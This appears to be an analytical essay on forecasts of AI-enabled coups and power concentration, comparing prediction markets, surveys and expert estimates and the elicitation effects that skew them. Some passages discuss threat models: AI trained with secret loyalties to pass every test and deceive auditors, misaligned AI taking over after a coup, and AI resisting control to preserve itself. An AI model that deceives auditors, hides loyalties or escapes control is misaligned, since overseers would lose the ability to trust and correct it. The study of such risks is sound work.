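A trader who thinks the chance is 10%, by contrast, pays $5 for 100 "Yes" tokens and expects $10 back in four years, a return of about 19% a year. Long waits therefore discourage bets against unlikely events much more than bets on them, so market prices tend to overstate small probabilities. For the same reason, near-certain events are priced too low, and one with a 99% chance may trade at 95 cents.

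Since September 2025, Polymarket has paid a reward of 4% a year on certain positions to keep long-term prices accurate. In the example, this adds about $15 over four years, which raises the trader's expected total to $114 and makes it worthwhile to correct the price. But the published list of eligible markets had 13 entries, all about elections, leaders leaving office or a ceasefire in Ukraine, so a position on a coup would not have earned the reward.

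#### Winners who can't collect

Many Manifold markets are about whether AI will wipe out humanity by some date. The LessWrong user scrooge mcduck points out that people who bet "Yes" can win only if they are dead, which makes the prices little better than an opinion poll.

Most bettors would survive a coup, so collecting winnings is less of a problem than with extinction, but a new regime might close the site or freeze its accounts. Someone who thinks a coup has a 10% chance, and expects to be paid in only half the cases where it happens, should pay no more than 5 cents for a token worth $1 if it does. This risk lowers prices, while the cost of tying up money until the question resolves raises low ones. Nobody knows the size of either effect for a question about a dictatorship, so readers can't correct for them.

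#### Vague rules and few forecasters

A former top trader on Manifold commented that the 2025 post's list of markets was misleading, partly because many of them depend on subjective rulings by their creators. One asked whether Trump's second term would be "the end of Democracy as we know it", and he thought common events might count as a yes. He suggested replacing it with questions that have clear answers, such as whether Trump is president on 1 March 2029 without a constitutional amendment, or whether at least four of ten named people are in prison or murdered by the end of 2028. Another commenter doubted that anyone could have named the right targets in advance in other countries that became autocracies.

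Many of these questions also have few participants. Another reply noted that the only Metaculus forecast above 3% on the list had 33 forecasters. Taking the median doesn't correct for assumptions that a small group shares. On Manifold, nine or fifteen traders set a price, and anyone with enough mana can move it.

### The dispute over democratic decline

*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a follow-up posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, argues that markets cannot price a slow slide into autocracy and that readers should trust political scientists instead. It compares nine forecasts from 8 October 2025 with their values on 5 March 2026. The median forecast moved by three percentage points. Meanwhile, according to the post, the experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, lowered their rating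 by 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The comparison fails because the two measures cover different periods. The experts' rating fell from 67 to 53 between November 2024 and April 2025, before the first of the two market readings. Forecasters could have accounted for the same bad news by October and had less reason to change their estimates afterwards. A critic in the comments also objected that a change in a probability can't be compared with a change in a quality score. Experts may think that democracy works much worse than it did and still see little change in the chance that it ends by 2030.

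The same critic disputed the follow-up's October figure of 26% for the "end of Democracy" market, remembering a price in the 40s. The 2025 post recorded 48%. The two posts differ on three more of the nine October values. With the figures published at the time, the median movement is five points instead of three, and two Manifold markets moved by more than 20 points.

The argument about money is stronger for Polymarket than for the other two platforms. The follow-up cites Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, who studied 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier betting site, and found prices 4.7 to 10.9 points off when more than 100 days remained. But they found that unlikely events were overpriced, as in the example of the coup token. If the end of American democracy is unlikely, this bias makes real-money markets overstate the danger, whereas the follow-up concludes that they understate it. The critic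 also made this objection.

The savings-account problem does not apply to Metaculus, because its users put up no money. Manifold's users can't move mana into a bank, and the critic noted that the site had long offered loans on open bets. Another defender of Metaculus, in the comments on the 2025 post, said that the forecast on its question about whether the United States will continuously remain a liberal democracy rose visibly after actions by the Trump administration. By this account, forecasters respond to events, and the site has fewer badly written questions than Manifold. However, Metaculus users still wait years for a score and have little reason to revisit a forecast about 2036.

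Expert ratings also have problems. The follow-up acknowledges that Democrats outnumber Republicans by 8.5 to 1 among the political scientists Bright Line Watch surveys, but says this matters little. In *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls most accusations of bias against existing democracy indices weak, but doubts that measures relying on expert opinion can convince a sceptic.

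The index he discusses is a compromise between the two approaches. Bright Line Watch selected 39 events that would damage American democracy, in areas such as elections, civil liberties and the rule of law, and Metaculus users forecast whether each will happen within a two-year period. The index is the average of the 39 probabilities. Its value of 39.7 in March 2026 means forecasters expected about 15 or 16 of the events to occur, not that they saw a 39.7% chance of American democracy ending.

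## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Elicitation is how a researcher gets a probability estimate from someone, including the question's wording, the answer scale, and any examples or feedback. For very unlikely events, the elicitation method can change the estimate more than any argument about the event does. Nobody appears to have tested this with questions about AI-enabled power concentration, so the evidence comes from questions about human extinction and the speed of AI progress.

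### Examples of rare events

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. It also asked 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, some of the same questions. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the graduates' estimates fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters, and that he wondered at first whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists.

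FRI then surveyed the graduates again with a different form, which listed ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1-in-X chance."

| Group | Median for human extinction by 2100 | Median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
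| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, answering in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, answering "1 in X" after seeing the examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' estimate of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, and their estimate of extinction caused by AI by a factor of 600,000. Four months of discussion had much less effect on the tournament's participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. On AI extinction, the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%.

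The lower figures aren't necessarily better. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, which shows only that they think extinction is very unlikely. An answer of 2% may mean no more than that, since, as Karger points out, people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

The new form also changed the examples and the number format together. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter thought the examples would matter more. Another expected the effect to persist with very few examples, because people usually see odds such as "1 in a million" in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

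By September 2024, FRI had not tried the new form on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, giving a personal view, expected a weaker effect on both, because the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A much weaker effect could still be large, since even a hundredfold drop would turn the experts' 3% into 0.03%.

Researchers can find out which form of question works better by asking about rare events of known frequency, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people favored some forms over others, but that he didn't know whether the finding would hold up.

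### Three wordings from AI Impacts

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts divided AI researchers at random among three questions about extinction:

| What respondents had to estimate | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
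| The chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so can't be more likely. The means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% for the general wording and 10% for the loss-of-control wording. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

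The median doubled, but this exaggerates the effect of the wording. The mean rose by only a fifth. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the wording. Because many people answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when that share passes one half.

The 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Respondents may think nearly all of the risk falls within the next 100 years, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. If forecasters generally pay little attention to time limits, a person's five-year estimate for power concentration may be nearly as high as their 30-year estimate would be.

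AI Impacts also asked 2,704 people to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction," was 9% and the median 5%. This mean is lower than the 16.2% in the table, even though the question assumes that very powerful AI exists and its worst category could include more than extinction. Having to assign probability to good outcomes as well probably lowered the answers.

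Grace and colleagues cite FRI's experiment as a reason for caution about their own results. They doubt that further examples of risks would make AI researchers give radically lower estimates, because those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher ones. This is weak evidence, because worried people have more reason to think about the risks, and their answers don't show how they would react to a list of rare events.

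The form of a question also affects forecasts of when AI will arrive. AI Impacts asked some people for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and others for the year by which it would reach a given probability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey in the series, says the two forms are logically equivalent but respondents don't treat them that way. In 2023, people who gave probabilities put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 34 years away, while those who gave years put it 17 years away. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

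The survey's forecasts of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations are even further apart, but the wording may not explain the whole gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after others about particular jobs. Anyone who uses these dates to estimate whether AI could entrench a dictator this century has to choose between them without knowing which is better.

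### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Experts on FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast what percentage of the panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the slow, moderate or rapid AI progress scenario as the best match for reality. When FRI published the first results in November 2025, it described these forecasts as if they were probabilities, writing that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

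Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, uses an Icelandic volcano to explain the difference between asking how likely an event is and asking what percentage of experts will say it has happened. Suppose a researcher asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will know whether it has, so the true percentage will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks there is a 51% chance of an eruption should therefore answer 100%, and someone who thinks the chance is 49% should answer 0%, though neither answer is the person's probability of an eruption.

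Panelists are more likely to disagree about AI progress than volcanologists are about an eruption, but the problem remains. Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 5% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

10% × 90% + 90% × 5% = 13.5%

while the single most likely share is 5%. She could reasonably report either, and neither is her 10%.

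Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied to Bouchard that forecasting the panel's vote lets FRI reward accurate answers. This is an advantage because people in 2030 can count the votes even if they disagree about whether progress was rapid. Murphy also agreed that FRI should have described the scenarios as the "best matching" of three. By 2 December, FRI had changed its report. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

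The correction did not settle Bouchard's original objection, which was that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents had no option for less progress than that, and Bouchard suspects that calling this scenario "slow" leads people to expect more. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard points out that FRI can't tell how much the wording matters from one version of a question. It would have to give another group a less ambitious slow scenario and compare the answers. Murphy said FRI was testing framing within the panel and would publish more about the tests.

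The panel's 25% chance of four or more authoritarian states assumes rapid progress, so the dispute doesn't affect it. But the 23% can't be used to turn that figure into an unconditional probability.

### How the figures on power concentration may be affected

The MIT panel's 18% and 11% are the figures closest to the graduates' first answers. The panel's 100-point scale came with no rare events for comparison, and experts who used whole points couldn't choose anything between 0% and 1%. The scale probably raised the answers, but it isn't clear by how much. AI Impacts also had people divide 100%, and got lower answers than when it asked about extinction directly. However, its scale included good outcomes, while every level of the MIT scale was an amount of harm.

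The 18% is also a mean, whereas FRI's experiment measured medians. In the earlier illustration, 64 experts answer 3.5% and 16 answer 76%. If the 64 saw a list of rare events and cut their answers to zero, the median would fall from 3.5% to zero, but the mean would fall only from 18% to 15.2%. Rare-event examples would therefore lower the panel's mean substantially only if they persuaded its most worried members, who are probably the hardest to persuade.

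Davidson gave his 10% estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States in a spoken interview. Karger gives an example of how misleading such numbers can be. In his paraphrase, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction. Asked whether she saw no chance of it, she said, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." She apparently meant that she wasn't very worried, but 15% is more than twice the tournament experts' estimate of extinction from all causes.

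Davidson had studied coups in detail, so his 10% probably deserves more weight than Khan's 15%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows whether quick answers are less accurate than considered ones, so there is no good basis for adjusting the 10% up or down. Davidson's 2% for the risk without AI is harder to interpret, because people are worst at telling small probabilities apart. If he meant only "very unlikely," AI could increase the risk by far more than the factor of five that his two numbers imply.

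80,000 Hours got its 0.3% estimate for stable totalitarianism by multiplying three probabilities. Each was at least 5%, so the organization never had to judge a very small probability directly. Someone who answered directly in percentages might have said 1% or 2%, which is three to six times as much, but that would not show that 0.3% is too low. The product may be too low if it omits some routes or if its steps are related. It may also be too high, because each input is a round percentage that somebody chose. If the 5% for success means "very unlikely" and the right number is 1 in 1,000, the total falls to about 1 in 16,000. FRI's experiment and AI Impacts' variations did not compare multiplied estimates with direct ones, so they don't show which are more accurate.

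Written estimates by people who have thought about a subject for years may depend less on the form of the answer. Ord's table uses the 1-in-X form and includes much smaller risks, such as 1 in 10,000 for naturally arising pandemics, but he still gave 1 in 50 to the row that includes dystopia. However, he chose both the form and the numbers, so he could have chosen a form that suited his beliefs.

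Examples could also raise estimates of a power grab. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, which is roughly a 2% chance per country per year if there were about 150 countries. A respondent who saw that figure would probably give a higher chance of an AI-enabled coup than one who saw only lightning deaths. A respondent who learned that mature democracies have hardly ever had a coup would probably give a lower one. To measure how much the examples affect these estimates, researchers would have to show different lists to different groups of experts and publish each group's answers.

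## Why the figures differ, and which can be compared

The table below lists published figures on AI-enabled power concentration, starting with the longest-lasting outcomes. It leaves out surveys that measure concern, forecasts of steps toward a power grab (such as nationalizing an AI company), and Metaculus's 13%, which is probably a share of the world's population rather than a probability.

| Source and date | Outcome | Place | Time horizon | Condition | Who answered, and how | Number |
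|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | Totalitarian government that lasts 1,000 years or more | World | Emerges within 1,000 years | None | One economist, judgement | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours, about 2024 | Stable totalitarianism | World or one large country | About 100 years | None | One organization, three steps multiplied | 0.3% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from "other anthropogenic risks," including dystopia | World | About 100 years | None | One philosopher, judgement | 2% |
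| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Existential catastrophe through misuse of AI | World | None | An AI catastrophe has occurred | 75 researchers, median share | 10–12.5% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future without an AI takeover or mass death | World | Ten years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | One researcher, judgement | 15% |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Chief executive uses AI to become dictator | Unclear | None | No AI takeover | One team, judgement | 2–20% |
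| Davidson, for the Future of Life Institute, 2025 | AI-enabled coup | United States | 30 years | None | One researcher, judgement | 10% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Successful coup, with or without AI | United States; China | Before 2040 | None | Open platform, median | 2%; 1% |
| Manifold, April 2026 | Coup attempt by elements of the Trump administration | United States | By January 2029 | None | 15 traders, play money | 38% |
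| Polymarket, April 2026 | Coup attempt | China | Before 2027 | None | Traders, real money | 6% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 answers | Catastrophic harm from AI-driven power centralization | Anywhere | Five years | No new countermeasures | About 80 experts, Delphi mean | 18% |
| The same panel | The same | Anywhere | Five years | Practical countermeasures | The same | 11% |
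| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Four or more authoritarian states | Ten largest economies | In 2040 | Rapid AI progress | Expert panel, median | About 25% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | *The Economist*'s index no longer rates the country a democracy | United States | Before 2030 | None | Open platform, median | 17% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | Most Western democracies stop being democratic | The West | By 2034 | None | 90 traders, play money | 6% |
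| Metaculus, November 2025 | An AI company is a military power | World | Five years after AGI | AGI, without extinction | 59 forecasters, median | 6% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | One AI company dominates the economy | World | Five years after AGI | AGI, without extinction | 70 forecasters, median | 6% |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | One government rules 80% of people and the economy | World | By 2100 | None | 145 forecasters, median | 6% |
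| Tomasik; Stafforini, before 2021 | A single decision-maker controls Earth | World | None | None | Two writers, separate judgements | 72%; 70% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go very badly with AI | World | None | None | One executive, judgement | 25% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Catastrophe in which AI systems take control | World | None | None | One forecaster, judgement | 70% |

Only Davidson and the AI Futures team estimate the chance that a few people use AI to seize power over a country or the world. The other figures cover a broader event, a narrower one, or a different one.

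### Severity, place and cause

Caplan and 80,000 Hours count only regimes that last a thousand years or more. Davidson would count a coup even if the new government collapsed within months, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks only about the state of each country in 2040. Nobody seems to have asked the same people both how likely a seizure of power is and how long it would last, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between Davidson's 10% and the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours comes from the thousand-year requirement.

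Davidson's 10% covers one country. An estimate for several countries would be higher, especially as he thinks the danger is greater in autocracies. Suppose that he gave 20% each for China and Russia, which is an invented figure, and that the three risks were independent. The chance of a coup in at least one of the three would be

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 42%

although his opinion of the United States had not changed.

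How much a coup matters elsewhere also depends on the country. On AXRP, Davidson said that a dictatorship in a weak country would be awful for its people but would probably have little influence on who controls space and its resources in the long term. The United States is different because it might lead in AI. While power there is divided, he expects American companies to compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down, and many Americans to oppose dominating friendly countries. A dictator could make the companies charge extortionate prices and use the country's lead to dominate other countries. An estimate for the United States is therefore more relevant to the worldwide outcomes in the table than an estimate for most other countries.

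Several rows do not require AI to be the cause. Metaculus's coup question would count a coup by officers who never used AI, and so would FRI's if the new regime was still authoritarian in 2040. Caplan's 5% includes hardly any risk from AI. Working out how much of such a figure comes from AI requires a second estimate that leaves AI out, like Davidson's 2%.

### Assumptions about AI progress and countermeasures

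Several figures, such as the FRI experts' 25%, are conditional on certain futures, so they need to be converted to unconditional probabilities before they can be compared with Davidson's 10%.

Assumptions about countermeasures seem to matter less. Ord's estimate of total existential risk doubles if people carry on as they are, and the MIT panel's 18% falls to 11% with practical countermeasures. But that 18% is 60 times the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours, so different assumptions about countermeasures can't explain much of the gap.

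*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions that countermeasures may seem to help more against larger risks because those have further to fall. This can't explain why the risk of power centralization persists, since it started slightly higher than the risk of AI pursuing its own goals but fell by seven percentage points rather than eight.

Countermeasures might have a much larger effect on the particular danger AI Futures Project worries about. Kastner writes there that a suitably concerned government should be able to stop a chief executive from making AI loyal to himself, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. For someone who agrees, the probability that an executive becomes a dictator depends mostly on whether the government becomes concerned in time. Two people with the same view of the technology could then give 2% and 20% because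 they disagree about how politicians will respond.

### Converting between time horizons

If a risk is the same every year, a probability p over T years can be converted to a period of t years with the formula

1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

| Published estimate | Over 5 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 5% over 1,000 years | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| 80,000 Hours, 0.3% over 100 years | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.3% |
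| Davidson, 10% over 30 years | 1.7% | 10% | 30% |
| MIT panel with countermeasures, 11% over 5 years | 11% | 50% | 90% |

On this basis, Caplan's and 80,000 Hours' estimates are nearly the same, while the MIT panel's 11% implies about a 50% chance of a catastrophe within thirty years.

A constant rate is a poor assumption for AI-enabled power grabs if the danger peaks during the transition to powerful AI, as Davidson expects, though it may be reasonable for earthquakes. For example, a forecaster might expect a risk of 0.05% a year for ten years, 2% a year for the next ten, and 0.05% a year after that. Her probabilities would be 0.25% over five years, 19% over thirty and 22% over a hundred. The constant-rate formula would convert her 19% to 3.5% over five years, which is 14 times her own estimate, and to 51% over a hundred years, which is more than twice her estimate.

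Caplan expected a world government to emerge only over centuries, so his estimate for the next hundred years would probably be less than a tenth of his 5%, or below 0.5%. Someone who accepted his 5% but expected AI to determine the outcome within decades would assign nearly all of it to this century.

Extending the MIT panel's five-year figure to thirty years raises a different problem. Some of the harms that count as catastrophic, such as a $100 billion loss, can happen repeatedly, and AI companies might cause more of them as they grow. A constant rate is less far-fetched for those harms than for a permanent seizure of power, which can happen only once. But the experts did not say how effective they expected countermeasures to be over thirty years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that the researchers chose five years so that experts could draw on observable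 trends while still allowing for sudden advances.

If readers don't know when a forecaster expects the danger to come, they can infer only that her probability for a longer period is at least as high as for a shorter one.

### Who answered, and when

The choice of respondents can change an estimate even if the question stays almost the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% and a median between 40% and 60% from an audience at Harvard University before the event. The question was adapted from AI Impacts' general wording about extinction or disempowerment. Among AI researchers in 2023, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%.

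The audience was self-selected, and people worried about AI may be more likely to attend such an event. The Harvard version also added a qualification about "unimpeded" AI development, offered ranges instead of a blank for a number, and came more than two years later. These other differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the choice of respondents.

The MIT panel probably had a milder form of the same problem, because experts estimated only the risks they claimed to know about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that people may be especially concerned about their own subject. The expertise of AI specialists is also of limited help, because nobody has a track record of predicting AI-enabled coups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that experts necessarily have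 no track record of predicting AGI either.

An estimate's date matters because opinions about AI change quickly. According to the same review, AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Ord's figures and the survey by Clarke and colleagues date from 2020, and Caplan's from 2008, all before that change. The same people might give quite different answers today.

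### How many coups could lead to stable totalitarianism?

Someone could accept both the 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States and the 0.3% for stable totalitarianism, but only by also accepting a limit on how often one leads to the other. Every case of stable totalitarianism that begins with such a coup counts toward both estimates, so

10% × P(stable totalitarianism, given such a coup) ≤ 0.3125%

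and at most 3.1% of these coups, or 1 in 32, can lead to stable totalitarianism. This calculation assumes that both estimates cover the same period, and that stable totalitarianism never begins in any other way. Changing either assumption lowers the limit:

| Assumption | Largest share of coups that can lead to stable totalitarianism |
|---|---|
| The coup risk is 10% over the century, and every case of stable totalitarianism begins with a coup in the United States | 3.1% |
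| The coup risk rises only to 12% over the century because the danger passes | 2.6% |
| The coup risk continues at a constant rate and reaches 30% over the century | 1.1% |
| The coup risk is 10% over the century, but two-thirds of cases begin elsewhere | 1.0% |

The limit is hard to reconcile with the steps behind the 0.3%. 80,000 Hours gives a leader a 5% chance of success if the technology allows entrenchment and he attempts it. Someone who had already used AI to seize power in the United States should have a better chance than the average leader who tries. If everyone who seized power this way went on to attempt entrenchment, US coups alone would contribute at least 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, which is more than the published total for all routes.

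Both estimates can still be right if many of these leaders would not impose totalitarian rule. In Kastner's scenario for AI Futures Project, one man controls most of the future and has a personality cult, yet people live in peace and prosperity. Kastner also thinks a more repressive police state, or even genocide, is possible. If 20% of coups produced a regime that lasted for millennia, and 15% of those regimes were totalitarian, then 3% of coups would lead to lasting totalitarian rule, which is the most the two estimates allow. If the figures were 50% and 20%, the share would be 10%, and either the 0.3% would have to rise to at least 1% or Davidson's 10% would have to fall to about 3%.

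A similar check on the AI Futures range gives a wider spread. With a 10% chance of an AI takeover, the range becomes 1.8% to 18%. If the range covers the same century, at most 17% of dictator-executives could create stable totalitarianism on the lowest guess, and at most 1.7% on the highest.

### Why coup, takeover and dystopia figures cannot be added

Adding Davidson's 10% for an AI takeover to his 10% for a coup gives 20%, which counts twice any coup that ends in an AI takeover. The chance of at least one of the two events is

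10% + 10% − (10% × the chance of an AI takeover, given a coup)

| Chance of an AI takeover if there is a coup | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 2% (a coup makes an AI takeover much less likely) | 19.8% |
| 10% (a coup makes no difference) | 19% |
| 50% (a coup makes an AI takeover much more likely) | 15% |
| 100% (an AI takeover always follows) | 10% |

Online commenters on the report by Davidson and colleagues disagreed about which row is closest to the truth. One argued that the remaining risk of an AI takeover would be much lower after a coup, because the coup would end the race between AI developers within the country, and perhaps the international race if the country had a large lead. The commenter also saw a coup as evidence about alignment, because AI systems able to take over a country would have handed the power to the person who instructed them.

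Another commenter expected reckless competition between countries to continue. Misaligned systems might also keep a human leader in place as long as he was useful to them. A successful coup in the United States would show that the world had failed to take obvious precautions that also protect against AI takeover, such as alignment audits and good information security.

The evidence about alignment is weaker than it appears, because a loyal AI and one exploiting its owner can look the same from outside. An observer could tell that the AI was loyal only if it didn't turn on its owner once it no longer needed him.

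Davidson made another argument on AXRP that favors the upper rows. He expects developers to be able to build secret loyalties before AI systems can scheme on their own, because a large research effort can teach an AI to pass every test, while a scheming AI would have to work out how to do it by itself. The first coups might then happen while an AI takeover was still difficult. But he agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that a plotter would probably want to spread his AI through the army and the economy faster than he otherwise would, making it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

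Figures for dystopia overlap with the other two. Ord's 2% includes any permanent world dictatorship, even one that began with a coup in the United States, so adding it to those figures would count that case twice. Christiano's 22%, 9% and 15% can be added because they are mutually exclusive parts of a single total.

The overlap also affects which risk to work on. One commenter supposed that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent one. Anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% would then have reason to welcome a human one. A defender of the report replied that people plotting a coup would greatly increase the risk from AI, for example by training it to deceive auditors and by carrying out plans they didn't fully understand. The defender added that most measures against coups, such as audits and guardrails, would also reduce the risk of an AI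 takeover. The defender accepted that merging all AI development into a single project would be a likely exception, because it might raise the risk of a coup while lowering the risk from misalignment.

### Disagreement that remains after matching the definitions

Some apparent conflicts between the estimates disappear when the definitions match:

| Estimates | Apparent conflict | After matching |
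|---|---|---|
| Caplan's 5% and 80,000 Hours' 0.3% | Caplan's is about 16 times higher | 0.5% and 0.3% a century, if the rate is constant |
| The MIT panel's 18% and Davidson's 10% | The estimate for five years exceeds the one for thirty | They measure different events, and no adjustment makes them comparable |
| Davidson's 10% and Metaculus's 2% for a coup in the United States | Davidson's is five times higher | Metaculus excludes power grabs by a sitting president or a company and stops at 2040, so both could be right |
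| Davidson's 10% and the AI Futures range | None, since the range includes 10% | Roughly comparable if the dictator rules the United States |
| The lowest and highest guesses in the AI Futures range | The highest is ten times the lowest | The conflict remains, because the team members answered the same question |

The agreement between Davidson and the AI Futures team is weak evidence that either is right, because Kastner's scenario draws heavily on the coup report Davidson co-wrote. Kastner also thanks Davidson and both co-authors for feedback and conversations. Caplan and 80,000 Hours agree for unrelated reasons, since 80,000 Hours starts with the AI route, which Caplan dismissed.

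Better definitions won't remove all of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more, and another quarter 30% or less. Solving one of these problems is far easier to define than a coup, so most of the gap must come from different expectations about AI.

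In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated which expectations about AI might explain the disagreement. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people working in or studying AI, and 111 replied, two-thirds of them academics. The survey gave everyone the same definition of AGI, as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, but the answers still fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people could always turn off. The other saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, industry professionals averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57.

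The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of the experts, 63% had heard at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that safety researchers should begin by explaining such concepts, but the survey can't show whether unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern or the other way round. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship.

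Field didn't ask about human power grabs, and the same split could have the opposite effect on those estimates. Experts who see AI as a tool that always obeys its owner may think an AI takeover is unlikely but a human power grab is more likely, because a dictator could rely on a robot army. Those who see AI as an agent that resists control may give a higher probability of AI takeover, yet expect a plot that depends on loyal AI to fail. The effect might be small, because experts who see AI as a tool may also expect it to be less powerful. Among all of Field's respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

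### A question that several groups could answer

To find out how much real disagreement there is, researchers could put the same question to several groups. For the United States, it might read:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035, will a group of at most twenty people gain control of the US federal government and keep it for at least twelve months, using AI systems to do work that would otherwise have required the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, officials or voters?

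A group would have "control" if it could overrule the president, Congress and the courts, and no election or court could remove it. The group could be a president and his aides. The organizers would name nine judges in advance, and seven would have to agree that the event had happened. The judges would come from several countries so that a new regime couldn't easily intimidate them all. Respondents would estimate the chance of that verdict, not the share of judges who would vote for it, which avoids the problem Bouchard found in FRI's question about AI progress. The question would include no assumptions about countermeasures, so respondents would have to allow for whatever they expect governments and companies to do.

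Some further questions would make the answers comparable with the existing estimates:

| Further question | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The same event by 2045 and by 2056 | When respondents expect the danger, without assuming a constant rate |
| The same event without the requirement that AI did the work | How much of the risk depends on AI |
| The same event in each of the other seven democracies among the ten largest economies, and in at least one of the eight | How the risk varies by country |
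| The chance that AI can replace most soldiers and officials by each date, and the chance of the event if it can and if it can't | How conditional and unconditional estimates relate |
| The chance that the group or its chosen successors still rule after 10, 100 and 1,000 years, and that their rule is totalitarian | How seizures of power relate to stable totalitarianism |
| 100 points divided among a human takeover, an AI takeover, a human takeover followed by an AI takeover, and neither | How much the risks overlap |

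The organizers could also check the answers for consistency. Suppose a respondent gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to replace most soldiers and officials, a 10% chance of the event if it can, and a 1% chance if it can't. Together, these imply a 4.6% chance of the event. If her direct answer was 2%, the organizers could show her the conflict and ask which number she wants to change.

The respondents should include superforecasters, AI specialists, and scholars of coups and democratic decline, a group FRI did not recruit for its expert panel. Everyone should answer, not only people who consider the risk their specialty. Within each group, the organizers could randomly assign half to answer in percentages and half in odds, then publish the median, mean and quartiles for each half.

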